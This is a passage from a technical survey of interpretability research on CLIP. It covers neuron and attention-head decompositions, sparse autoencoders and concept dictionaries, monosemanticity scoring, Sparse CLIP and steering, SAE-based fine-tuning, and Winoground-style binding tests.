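$$\phi_n^l(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\;\sum_{h}\;\sum_{i}\;\big(p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\big)\;\big(P\,W^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\big)$$

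The first bracket is a number that depends on the image. The second is a fixed vector in the joint embedding space, so researchers can use captions to interpret it.

An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. An image has three tokens, and the neuron's activations on them are 4, 1 and 0. Head A's attention weights for the three tokens are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, so it picks up 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.2 = 2.2 units of the neuron's signal. Head B's weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, so it picks up 0.5 units. If the fixed vectors are (0.3, 0.1) for head A and (−0.2, 0.4) for head B, the second-order effect is

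$$2.2\,(0.3,\,0.1)+0.5\,(-0.2,\,0.4)=(0.56,\,0.42)$$

On another image, the heads might pick up 1.1 and 1.0 units, making the effect (0.13, 0.51), which points in quite a different direction. So a neuron's second-order effect can vary in direction as well as size, even though the neuron always writes in the same direction.

The formula leaves out some of a neuron's effects on the output. The neuron can change where later heads attend, and it can activate or suppress neurons in later MLPs. Gandelsman and colleagues did not study either effect. They handle layer normalisation much as they did for attention heads.

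### Few images per neuron, one direction per neuron

Most of the experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 ImageNet images, then measured zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy dropped most for layers 8 to 10. The MLPs in these layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, layers 9 to 11. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller and more layers contributed.

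For layer 9, they compared this with the ordinary kind of ablation, which replaces the neurons' activations and lets later layers respond:

| Effect ablated in layer 9 | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along the main direction |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | 52.3% | 11.0% |
| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to self-repair. Both experiments ablated all of layer 9, so its neurons could not have replaced one another, and any compensation must have come from later layers. The same difference would appear if later layers normally cancel part of the neurons' signal, because ordinary ablation removes both the signal and the cancellation. The 52.3% is closer to what CLIP would lose if layer 9 stopped working. The 29.6% measures how much of the output arrives along one set of paths with everything else unchanged.

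To find out how many images each neuron matters for, the researchers ranked the images by the size of the neuron's second-order effect. For every neuron in a layer at once, they kept the largest effects and replaced the rest with the average, and accuracy hardly changed. When they instead replaced only the effects on each neuron's top 100 images, accuracy fell significantly. They conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. A layer can still matter for nearly every image, since different images depend on different neurons.

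They also tested whether one direction is enough to describe a neuron. A neuron in layer 9 reaches the output through 24 heads, 12 in each of the two remaining layers, so its effect could point in many directions. From the images with the largest effects, the researchers calculated the main direction r (the first principal component) and used the approximation

$$\phi_n^l(I)\approx x_n^l(I)\,r_n^l+b_n^l$$

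where x depends on the image and b is a constant. Replacing every neuron's effect in a layer with this approximation had a negligible effect on accuracy. But the table shows that the main direction accounts for only 48.2% of the variance, so about half of the variation is lost. That half may be irrelevant to ImageNet's classes, or it may average out over the thousands of neurons in a layer. A single direction is thus a good summary for this kind of classification but may be a worse one for other tasks.

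### Describing a neuron with a few texts

Since r lies in the joint embedding space, Gandelsman and colleagues could approximate it as a weighted sum of text vectors:

$$r_n^l\approx\sum_{j}\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)$$

Here M_text(t_j) is CLIP's vector for text t_j, and nearly all the weights γ are zero. The algorithm, called orthogonal matching pursuit, works in steps:

1. Choose the text whose vector best matches the direction.
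2. Recalculate the weights of all the texts chosen so far.
3. Subtract their weighted sum from the direction, and choose the next text to match what remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list has the desired length.

A negative weight means that the neuron pushes the image vector away from that text. The researchers used up to 30,000 common English words as candidates, or about 28,000 image descriptions that ChatGPT had written for the ImageNet classes. These are four neurons from layer 9:

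| Neuron | Top words | One of the top image descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | snowy, frost, closings, advent | "Picture with falling snowflakes" |
| 391 | woodworking, swelling (negative), cedar, heirloom | "Image with a traditional wooden sled" |
| 2137 | refreshments, gelatin, sour, cosmopolitan | "Photo with a lime garnish" |
| 2914 | motorhome, yacht, cirrus, cabriolet | "Photo that features a stretch limousine" |

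Neuron 2914 is one example of a polysemantic neuron. Its top words include names for a boat and two road vehicles, and the images with the largest second-order effects show cars and boats. Because the neuron has one main direction, it adds some of "cabriolet" to the image vector even when the picture shows only a yacht. The other top image descriptions mention a pinstriped suit, a celebrity endorsing a brand and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff.

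Apart from the dog, much of this list could belong to the single topic of wealth, which limousines, yachts, cabriolets, pinstriped suits and celebrity endorsements all suggest. So whether the neuron responds to one concept or several depends on how broadly we define a concept. Gandelsman and colleagues present such examples but don't report what share of neurons is polysemantic.

The four texts shown for each neuron are also only the start of a longer list. Accuracy came close to the intact model's when the researchers used 128 texts per neuron. Full descriptions did better than single words in short lists but not in longer ones. The joint space of ViT-B/32 has 512 dimensions, and an algorithm that can pick 128 texts from tens of thousands could probably approximate many arbitrary directions in it quite well. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the first four texts describe the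 neuron adequately.

### Predicting CLIP's mistakes

The descriptions can also be used to predict CLIP's mistakes. If a neuron adds some "car" to the image vector whenever it detects a boat, then boats should sometimes push CLIP towards the label "car". Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. For each pair, they used the descriptions to predict which unrelated concepts would push CLIP towards the wrong class. They then generated pictures of the correct class that included such concepts, and removed by hand any that showed the wrong class or lacked the correct one.

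Averaged over three runs, the share of pictures CLIP misclassified ranged from 5.3% for horses classified as automobiles to 22.7% for dogs classified as deer. When the researchers chose the concepts using random neurons instead, CLIP misclassified at most 1.3%. Descriptions based on indirect effects led to error rates between 0% and 6.3%. A simpler method, which skipped the neurons and chose words whose vectors pointed towards the wrong class, led to rates between 0% and 5.0%.

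The comparison with random neurons is good evidence that the descriptions contain information about CLIP's output. The advantage over the simpler method is less certain for some pairs. For birds classified as frogs, for example, the averages were 8.0 and 5.0, with standard deviations of 4.5 and 2.9 over three runs. Most of the pictures did not mislead CLIP, partly because the image generator sometimes left out important elements of the description. Another neuron may also suppress the one that should cause the error.

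The researchers also used the directions to locate objects. They chose the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions best matched a class name and averaged their activations on each patch. The resulting maps matched hand-drawn outlines for 78.1% of pixels, compared with 76.5% for the sum over patches from the earlier decomposition. Because they chose the neurons only by what they add to the output, finding them active on the right part of the image supports the link between the directions and the class names.

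### Neurons and heads in the ResNet encoder

The ResNet versions of CLIP apply a ReLU after each residual connection, so their output isn't a simple sum over layers. The calculation after the last convolutional layer does split exactly, however. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, divided the image vector into one term for every pair of a last-layer neuron n and an attention-pooling head h:

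$$M(I)=\sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^h(I)\,z_{i,n}(I)\Big)\,W^{n,h}$$

Here z is the neuron's activation at position i (plus a fixed value for that position), α is the head's attention to that position, and W^{n,h} is the neuron's row in the head's matrix. The model they studied most, RN50x16, has 48 such heads.

They then approximated each term by a single direction, as Gandelsman and colleagues had done for the vision transformer, and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

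| What the approximation keeps | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (intact model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two directions per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The result for pairs follows from the formula, though Bu and Gandelsman present it as a finding. Everything in the large bracket is a number and W^{n,h} is a fixed vector, so a pair can only contribute along one direction. The rows for whole neurons are more informative because the 48 heads can send a neuron's signal in different directions, in proportions that change from image to image. One direction can't capture that variation.

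A few pairs also contribute much more than the rest. Keeping the top 20% of pairs and replacing the others with their averages lowered accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping only the top 10% of pairs preserved nearly 38 percentage points more accuracy than keeping only the top 10% of neurons.

Some neuron-head pairs capture a narrower concept than the neuron does alone. Neuron 624 contributes most to images of butterflies, but together with head 21, it contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. The head's own top images do not resemble these, and its descriptions are unrelated words ("slr", "vantage" and "jetta"). Bu and Gandelsman looked for more such cases in six neurons. They used ChatGPT to compare the top images, then checked about five of the 48 heads by eye, and found narrower concepts in all six neurons.

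It is less clear that pairs are generally easier to interpret than neurons. Bu and Gandelsman measured how similar the top ten images are for each neuron and each pair, and report that far more pairs than neurons have very similar images. But there are 48 times as many pairs as neurons, so this would be true even if the same proportion of each were easy to interpret. Some pairs are also still polysemantic. The text descriptions also miss the narrower concepts. For example, the top words for the butterfly-clothing pair are "butterfly", "roses" (with a negative weight) and "grizzlies", and the pair's direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

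Using both parts of a pair did help with outlining objects of many classes in a photograph. Bu and Gandelsman multiplied a map of where the neuron is active by a map of where the head's contribution matches the class name. The average overlap with the correct outlines was 26.2%, compared with 24.7% for the heads' maps alone and 16.5% for the neurons' maps alone. This took 20,000 pairs per class. The overlap was 20.0% with the 100 pairs closest to the class name, so the improvement doesn't come from a small set of pairs that each represent the class well.

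### Why the ResNet neurons seemed easier to interpret

In 2021, Goh and colleagues judged 76% of a sample of ResNet neurons interpretable, and OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a post about the same research, describes most neurons in RN50x4 as "readily interpretable". Gandelsman and colleagues emphasise that a neuron in the vision transformer can represent many unrelated concepts. The two studies examined different architectures and layers, and judged neurons by different criteria.

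The criterion probably explains much of the contrast. Goh and colleagues looked at the images and words that activate a neuron and accepted a broad theme as an interpretation. By that standard, neuron 2914 might count as a luxury or vehicle neuron. The type of evidence also matters a lot, as the ResNet results show. The top images for neuron 2384 in RN50x16 show routers, but its top words are "kobe", "alfa" (with a negative weight) and "redmond". Another neuron's top images show people, while its words are "smileys", "masterpieces" and "affiliated". Both neurons are in the layer that Goh and colleagues examined, though in a larger model. A mixed list of words is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds to a mixture of things.

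Goh and colleagues had also tried describing neurons by their output, by searching for the text that a given neuron supports most strongly. They found phrases about smiles for a happiness neuron and phrases about inmates for a neuron that responds to jails. In these cases the descriptions agree with the images that activate the neurons, but the researchers picked the examples from a set of 28.

Differences between layers may also contribute. The ResNet neurons were in the last convolutional layer, while neuron 2914 is in the tenth of twelve layers. Zimmermann and colleagues had found CLIP's later layers easier to interpret.

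There is less evidence that the architecture matters. The same experiment included a ResNet and a transformer version of CLIP, and individual neurons within one network differed much more than the networks did. Judged by output directions, the ResNet neurons are more complicated, because a single direction is nearly enough to describe what a transformer neuron contributes to the output but not what a ResNet neuron does. However, a neuron with a single direction can still be polysemantic, as the example of yachts and cabriolets shows.

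Training may also affect how easy features are to interpret. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers by asking 377 people to predict where in an image a feature would be active or to describe what it represents. Features from CLIP, SigLIP and two DINO models were harder to interpret than those from transformers of the same size trained on labelled images. The features were directions learned by sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, and the study included no ResNets.

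## Learning sparse dictionaries of concepts from CLIP's activations

A neuron that responds to yachts, limousines and pinstriped suits is an awkward unit for describing what CLIP represents. Researchers have therefore tried to write CLIP's vectors as sums of a few directions, each representing one concept. These directions form a dictionary, which can come from a fixed list of words or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on CLIP's activations.

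### A fixed dictionary of words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, built a fixed vocabulary from the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400m, a large collection of image-text pairs. They left out terms whose text vectors were nearly identical. SpLiCE then finds a small set of terms whose vectors add up to roughly the image vector.

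Finding the shortest possible list is hard to compute, so SpLiCE penalises the sum of the weights instead of counting the terms. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) sets out this easier problem. With the requirement that no weight is negative, it reads

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \|z-Cw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1$$

where z is the image vector, the columns of C are the concept vectors, and w holds one weight per concept. A larger λ gives a shorter list. Bhalla and colleagues recommend about 10 to 30 concepts per image.

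The sparse text descriptions of neurons allowed negative weights, but SpLiCE doesn't, because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. Even antonyms don't point in opposite directions in CLIP's space. SpLiCE first subtracts the average image vector from each image vector and the average concept vector from each concept vector to correct for the gap between image and text vectors.

The method assumes that CLIP represents a picture of two things roughly as the sum of its vectors for each. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues placed two ImageNet photographs in opposite corners of a blank image and fitted the combined image's vector with a weighted sum of the two photographs' vectors. The average weights were 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. The cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the combined image's vector was 0.76, which squares to about 0.58, so the sum leaves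 out roughly 40% of the vector's squared length. Any two CLIP image vectors already point partly the same way, which makes the fit look better than it would for unrelated directions.

SpLiCE's reconstructions nearly match the original vectors in zero-shot accuracy, but their cosine similarity to the originals is low. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that SpLiCE keeps the semantic content and loses the rest. However, zero-shot classification compares an image only with captions, so it can't detect the loss of visual information that captions don't express.

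The word lists can still reveal patterns in a dataset. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small labelled pictures, SpLiCE found that "woman" and "swimwear" tend to occur together, because many of the pictures of women show them in swimwear.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation z into a long list of latents h, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild z from that list:

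$$h=\text{ReLU}\big(W_e(z-b)\big),\qquad \hat z=W_d\,h+b$$

The columns of W_d are the dictionary's directions, and each latent measures how much of its direction to add. W_e, W_d and b are learned, while CLIP's weights stay fixed. The original version of the SAE minimises

$$\|z-\hat z\|_2^2+\lambda\|h\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second keeps most latents at zero.

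Suppose a two-dimensional activation is (3, 1), b is zero, and the dictionary contains dog (1, 0), snow (0, 1) and car (−0.6, −0.8). If the encoder uses the same directions, their dot products with the activation are 3, 1 and −2.6. The ReLU sets the last one to zero, so the latents are 3 for dog, 1 for snow and 0 for car. The decoder then rebuilds (3, 1) exactly.

With λ = 0.5, however, this perfect answer has a loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Lowering the two active latents to 2.75 and 0.75 adds an error of 0.125 but reduces the penalty to 1.75, for a total of 1.875. Training therefore favours latents that are too small. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) lists this shrinkage as a known drawback of the penalty, along with dead latents, which never activate.

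A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input. With k = 1, the SAE in the example keeps dog at its full value of 3 and drops snow, so the reconstruction is (3, 0). The choice of k is arbitrary, and reconstruction gets worse if a user later changes it. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping n × k latents for n inputs, so one input can use more latents than another. Both versions can produce dead latents. A common remedy is to train some of these to reconstruct what the active latents missed.

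### Latents for patches of an image

An SAE trained on CLIP's final vector describes the image as a whole but doesn't show where each concept appears. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained one on the individual tokens instead. Their PatchSAE takes its input from the residual stream after layer 11 of 12 in CLIP ViT-B/16. Each token there is a vector of 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 49,152 latents, 64 times that number.

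To interpret a latent, the researchers collected the ImageNet images that activated it most and measured how varied their class labels were. Many latents that activated rarely and weakly responded to images with a mixture of labels and had no clear meaning. Latents that activated often and strongly were easier to interpret. Some matched a single class, others matched a shared style, and one detected the written word "MILK".

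The activations on each patch also show where in an image a latent is active. For two pictures of hens in different styles, the same latent was active on the hen in both, while latents for "yellow" and "net" were active in only one. These are selected examples, like the neurons in early studies of CLIP. But Lim and colleagues also switched off latents while CLIP classified images, and found that the latents carry information CLIP uses to distinguish classes.

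A map alone doesn't show how much of the image a latent depends on. A latent labelled "dog" could respond to fur in one patch or to evidence from the whole picture. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) call this difference information scope in *Beyond Semantics*. They measured it by cropping each image twice, shifting the second crop by one patch. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and surroundings differ slightly. A latent that depends only on local content should activate on the same patches both times.

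The difference between the two activation maps is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that activation would have to travel to turn one map into the other. The score for latent j is

$$\text{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{K\,D}\sum_{m=1}^{K}\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(m)},M_{j,2}^{(m)}\big)$$

where the two M's are the maps for image m, scaled to sum to one, K is the number of images (five in the study), and D is the diagonal of the shared area. In ViT-B/16 the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If all of a latent's activation jumped five patches, its score would be about 0.27. Latents above 0.14 counted as global for this model.

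Ro and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on image tokens from the last layer of three CLIP encoders, with k = 30 and dictionaries of 24,576 or 32,768 latents. Between 15% and 32% of the latents were global. In ViT-L/14, the global latents had an average activation of 2.7 on ordinary tokens and 171.6 on outlier tokens, which have unusually large vectors and often lie in plain background areas. Earlier research had found that outlier tokens hold information about the whole image instead of their own patch.

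The researchers then subtracted either the local or the global latents from the tokens and trained linear probes on what was left. The table gives, as percentages, accuracy for ImageNet classes and mean overlap with the correct outlines for ADE20K, a test of labelling every pixel.

| Encoder and task | Intact | Global latents removed | Local latents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
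| ViT-L/14, ImageNet | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ImageNet | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |
| ViT-B/16, ADE20K | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
| ViT-L/14, ADE20K | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, ADE20K | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

Removing the local latents made outlines much less accurate in all three encoders, as expected if these latents describe individual patches. The classification results are less clear. In the third encoder, accuracy rose whichever group the researchers removed. Ro and colleagues suggest that global latents become more useful for classification in larger models or at higher resolution.

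The subtraction also leaves in place everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, which may help the probes. Only the class token reaches CLIP's output, so image tokens from the last layer don't affect that output. The experiment therefore shows what the tokens contain, which matters for systems that use them directly, as many VLMs do.

### Scoring how monosemantic a latent is

Tens of thousands of latents are too many to inspect by hand, so Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) proposed an automatic monosemanticity score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. The score measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. It is the average cosine similarity between the vectors that a separate image encoder produces for those images, with more weight on images that activate the latent strongly.

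Sparser codes and wider dictionaries raised the score, which agreed with human judgement in a large study. Matryoshka SAEs, also called hierarchical SAEs, did best. They learn to reconstruct a vector at several levels of detail, so a small part of the code must be enough to reconstruct a rough version of the vector. Zaigrajew and colleagues developed such an SAE for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

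A sparser code also reconstructs the vector less accurately. Jacquier and colleagues measured this trade-off for TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on CLIP ViT-L/14 and ImageNet:

| Active latents (k) | Variance reconstructed | Monosemanticity score | Class purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 77.5% | 0.498 | 22.0% |
| 64 | 82.4% | 0.464 | 15.0% |
| 128 | 87.3% | 0.424 | 10.3% |

Class purity is the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. Even at k = 32, the average is only 22%, which is too low for most latents to be detectors of a single ImageNet class. A latent with low purity isn't necessarily polysemantic, though, since a latent for "red" should activate on images from many classes.

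Part of the trade-off is avoidable. When Jacquier and colleagues added a penalty on the activations that TopK discards, the monosemanticity score at k = 64 rose from 0.464 to 0.505, while the reconstructed variance stayed at 82.4%.

The choice of encoder can distort the score. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that pairs of images from Mini-ImageNet had an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP ViT-B/32 but only 0.07 in DINOv3. A latent that responded to images at random would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP's vectors. Scores from different encoders aren't comparable, and those based on CLIP need to be reported with that baseline.

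Their own score needs no second encoder. It treats each image as the set B of latents it activates, and compares two images by their overlap:

$$J(B_1,B_2)=\frac{|B_1\cap B_2|}{|B_1\cup B_2|}$$

A latent's score is the average overlap between the sets of latents activated by pairs of images that activate it. If one image activates latents for wings, beak and sky, and another activates wings, beak and water, they share two of four latents, so the overlap is 0.5. This avoids the problem with cosine similarity but gives higher scores to latents whose concept always appears in the same surroundings. A latent that responded only to red would still score low.

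### Do the scores predict the effect of removing latents?

A high-scoring latent should be easier to use in an intervention, because removing it should remove one concept and little else. Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on CLIP's class token, using TopK and BatchTopK with various values of k and dictionary sizes. For each SAE, they trained a linear probe to recognise 100 classes from the latents. They then zeroed the latents with the largest probe weights for a class and measured how much accuracy on that class fell. The table shows how strongly an SAE's average score correlated with that drop.

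| Latents removed per class | Cosine-similarity score | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.41 (not significant) |
| 32 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.16 (not significant) |

Both scores predict the effect well when only a few latents are removed. But each correlation compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show that the highest-scoring latents within one SAE have the most specific effects. Sparsity may also explain much of the correlation. When fewer latents are active, the scores tend to be higher and the probe relies on fewer latents for each class, so removing one hurts classification more. Comparing latents within a single SAE would be a stronger test.

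The experiment also measured a new probe's accuracy, so it doesn't show whether CLIP itself uses these latents.

### Building sparsity into CLIP's training

The SAEs described so far were applied to existing CLIP models. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained new models with sparse outputs. They changed the usual training in two ways, adding a ReLU after the last projection to prevent negative values and giving the joint embedding space 72 times as many dimensions. For ViT-L/14, this means 55,296 dimensions instead of 768.

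Neither change works alone. In small trials, the ReLU without the extra dimensions lowered accuracy, and the extra dimensions without the ReLU left every entry active. Adding an L1 penalty or TopK to the training also gave worse results than the ReLU, probably because these forced the output to be sparse too early. The researchers controlled the final sparsity with a cap on the multiplier that CLIP applies to its similarities. They trained two sparse models and an ordinary one on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Except for the first row, the figures are percentages of correct answers:

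| Measure | Ordinary | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of entries active | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 | 77.0 |
| Average of six classification sets | 75.1 | 75.6 | 75.1 |
| Finding the image for a caption | 45.5 | 43.7 | 41.8 |
| Finding the caption for an image | 62.7 | 59.9 | 57.0 |

The sparse models classify images about as well as the ordinary one but are worse at matching images with captions. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse vectors mainly represent an image's main subject, while the captions in that test often mention several subjects. The wider projection gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, so the team can't tell whether sparsity itself caused the gains in classification.

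On ImageNet, the sparser model uses an average of 344 of its 55,296 entries per image, far more than the 10 to 30 concepts of SpLiCE and more than a person could easily read. Qin and colleagues measured how interpretable the entries are with Clarity, another average of cosine similarities between the images that activate an entry. The sparser model scored 0.559, while two SAEs that other researchers had trained on existing CLIP models scored 0.519 and 0.521. The dataset's baseline of 0.485 accounts for most of each score, because the vectors again come from CLIP. At least one of the two SAEs was also trained on a smaller CLIP model, so training for sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

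A clearer advantage of Sparse CLIP is that most of its entries respond to both images and text, according to Qin and colleagues. They contrast this with the findings of Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), who trained SAEs on ordinary CLIP's image and text vectors and found that most latents responded to only one of the two. An entry that responds to both can be named after the words that activate it most. One entry in Sparse CLIP responds to British money, buildings and food, and to the names of British cities.

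Because the researchers had trained Sparse CLIP themselves, they could also follow its entries during training. Most were already multimodal after 1% of training, but their meanings kept changing. One entry responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham. Ordinary CLIP may learn its concepts differently.

### Steering a model through its latents

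Steering means changing a latent to produce an intended change in the output. Pach and colleagues used SAE latents to steer a VLM's text output without labelled examples of the concepts. *Steering CLIP's Vision Transformer with Sparse Autoencoders* (Joseph et al., 2025) systematically tested how well latents can steer CLIP itself.

Qin and colleagues tested steering on a larger scale with Sparse CLIP. They connected it to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked the combined model to name the main subject of each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. For each image, they used the text encoder to find the entries most active for the correct class name, set those entries to zero, and raised the entries for a randomly chosen class to a fixed strength.

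The answers moved away from the correct class and towards the new one, as measured by a model that compares the meanings of texts. Changing more entries, or raising them further, strengthened the effect until the VLM began giving abnormally long answers. Changing one or two entries at a strength of 2.0 worked well, with little risk of such answers.

This is causal evidence that the entries affect what the VLM writes. But the question called for only a short answer naming the main subject, so the test couldn't show whether the rest of a longer description would have stayed the same.

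### Using latents to follow fine-tuning

SAEs can also show what changes inside CLIP when someone adapts it to a new task. Lim and colleagues examined methods that leave CLIP's weights fixed and train only a few extra tokens. The latents hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from new links between existing latents and the task's classes.

Ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the weights, has a much larger effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK SAE on the image vectors of CLIP ViT-B/16, then applied it to the same model after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Only 19% of the original latents stayed active, and the SAE's errors were larger than the variation in the vectors. The SAE fit too poorly to show which concepts the model had lost. A similarity measure that doesn't depend on the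 SAE fell from 1.00 to 0.40, so the representation did change substantially.

They then used the SAE to limit such changes. If Δr is the change in an image's vector and Δs the change in its latents, their method, SAE-FT, adds to the training loss

$$\lambda_1\|\Delta r-W_d\,\Delta s\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{p}\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{inactive}}|s_k|$$

where p is the number of latents, and "inactive" refers to the latents that were zero for this image before fine-tuning. The first term penalises changes that the dictionary can't express. The second discourages new latents, so the model mostly adjusts the strength of those it already used. In one example, CLIP had mistaken a pirate ship for a schooner. SAE-FT kept the "schooner" latent but made "pirate ship" stronger.

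A simpler method penalises any change in the vector by its squared length, without an SAE. The last two columns give accuracy in percent on ImageNet and on four altered versions of it, such as sketches:

| Model | Original latents kept | ImageNet | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 100% | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19% | 81.3 | 59.1 |
| Squared-length penalty | 67% | 82.8 | 64.5 |
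| SAE-FT | 78% | 82.9 | 64.6 |

SAE-FT scored only 0.1 points higher than the simple penalty, a gain Morelli and colleagues call marginal. It did better on photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations, scoring 38.1 to the penalty's 34.7, but the two methods tied on satellite images. Limiting the size of the change therefore seems to matter more for accuracy than knowing which concepts changed. The SAE is useful mainly because it lets researchers examine the changes.

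### What the dictionaries lose

An SAE's reconstruction errors can reduce CLIP's accuracy. When Qin and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with the output of an SAE from Prisma, an open interpretability toolkit, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.8% to 67.5%. The SAEs that Filus and Pokuciński trained on CLIP reconstructed between 67% and 90% of the variance.

Latents also did worse than ordinary activations as inputs to a probe. A linear probe recognised 89.8% of images correctly from CLIP's original vectors. The best result from SAE latents was 88.2%, and accuracy ranged from 56% to 72% with only ten active latents. Latents from SAEs trained on DINOv3 and on BLIP2, another image-text model, also did worse than the original activations. A researcher who only wants to detect a known concept therefore has little reason to train an SAE, which is more useful for finding concepts that nobody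 has listed.

An SAE can reconstruct an activation perfectly even when its latents don't match the concepts in the model. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three concepts in two dimensions. The concepts have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right dictionary returns latents of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which rebuild the activation perfectly but understate the strongest concept and miss the third entirely.

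Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE recovers the true concepts when concepts are so rare that hardly any input contains more than one. Their proof assumes that activations are exact sums of concepts, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Ordinary photographs contain many concepts, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, although an SAE may still find useful directions.

The theory also bears on whether two training runs would find the same dictionary. Cui and colleagues prove that the best solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents, only when concepts are extremely rare and the dictionary has exactly as many entries as there are concepts. Nobody knows how many concepts there are in CLIP. Jacquier and colleagues trained each SAE three times and averaged the scores, but SAEs with equal scores can have different latents. A latent that appears in a single run could therefore reflect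 that run as much as it reflects CLIP.

CLIP's final vector may not need a large dictionary. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings*, Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) introduced CEDAR, which rotates the space without changing its number of dimensions. It learns a rotation that lets a few coordinates reconstruct each vector, and names each coordinate after the closest word in CLIP's text space. Since a rotation is reversible, it loses no information until the user discards the smaller coordinates.

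Rotating AlexNet's neurons had made them much harder to name. But CLIP's final vector comes from a linear projection, not a non-linearity, so its original axes have no special role and a rotation can improve them. In a user study on CoCa, a relative of CLIP, participants preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those from the Matryoshka SAE of Zaigrajew and colleagues, and judged more of CEDAR's concepts relevant to the image. The study compared short lists of words, so the SAE's weaker result could come from how its latents were named as well as from the latents themselves.

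## Tests of whether CLIP links attributes to the right objects

A dictionary of concepts can describe a picture as containing red, blue, a cube and a sphere without recording which object is red. Linking each attribute to its object is known as binding. These two captions use the same words but describe different pictures:

- "a red cube and a blue sphere"
- "a blue cube and a red sphere"

A bag-of-words model treats a text as an unordered set of concepts. It might add up one vector per concept:

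$$v=w_{\text{red}}+w_{\text{cube}}+w_{\text{blue}}+w_{\text{sphere}}$$

Both captions give the same sum, so they get the same score with every image. Their scores can differ only if the vector includes a part that depends on the pairing, such as a direction for "red cube".

### Two images and two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a test of 400 examples, each with two photographs and two captions. The two captions contain the same words in a different order, as in "the tree is in the shopping cart" and "the shopping cart is in the tree". Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs.

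A model scores all four pairings of two images and two captions. It passes the text test if it scores the right caption higher for each image, the image test if it scores the right image higher for each caption, and the group test if it does both. Random scores would pass the text and image tests 25% of the time each, because each test requires two correct choices. They would pass the group test one time in six, because the two correct pairings must have the two highest scores.

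| | Text (%) | Image (%) | Group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| Crowd workers | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |

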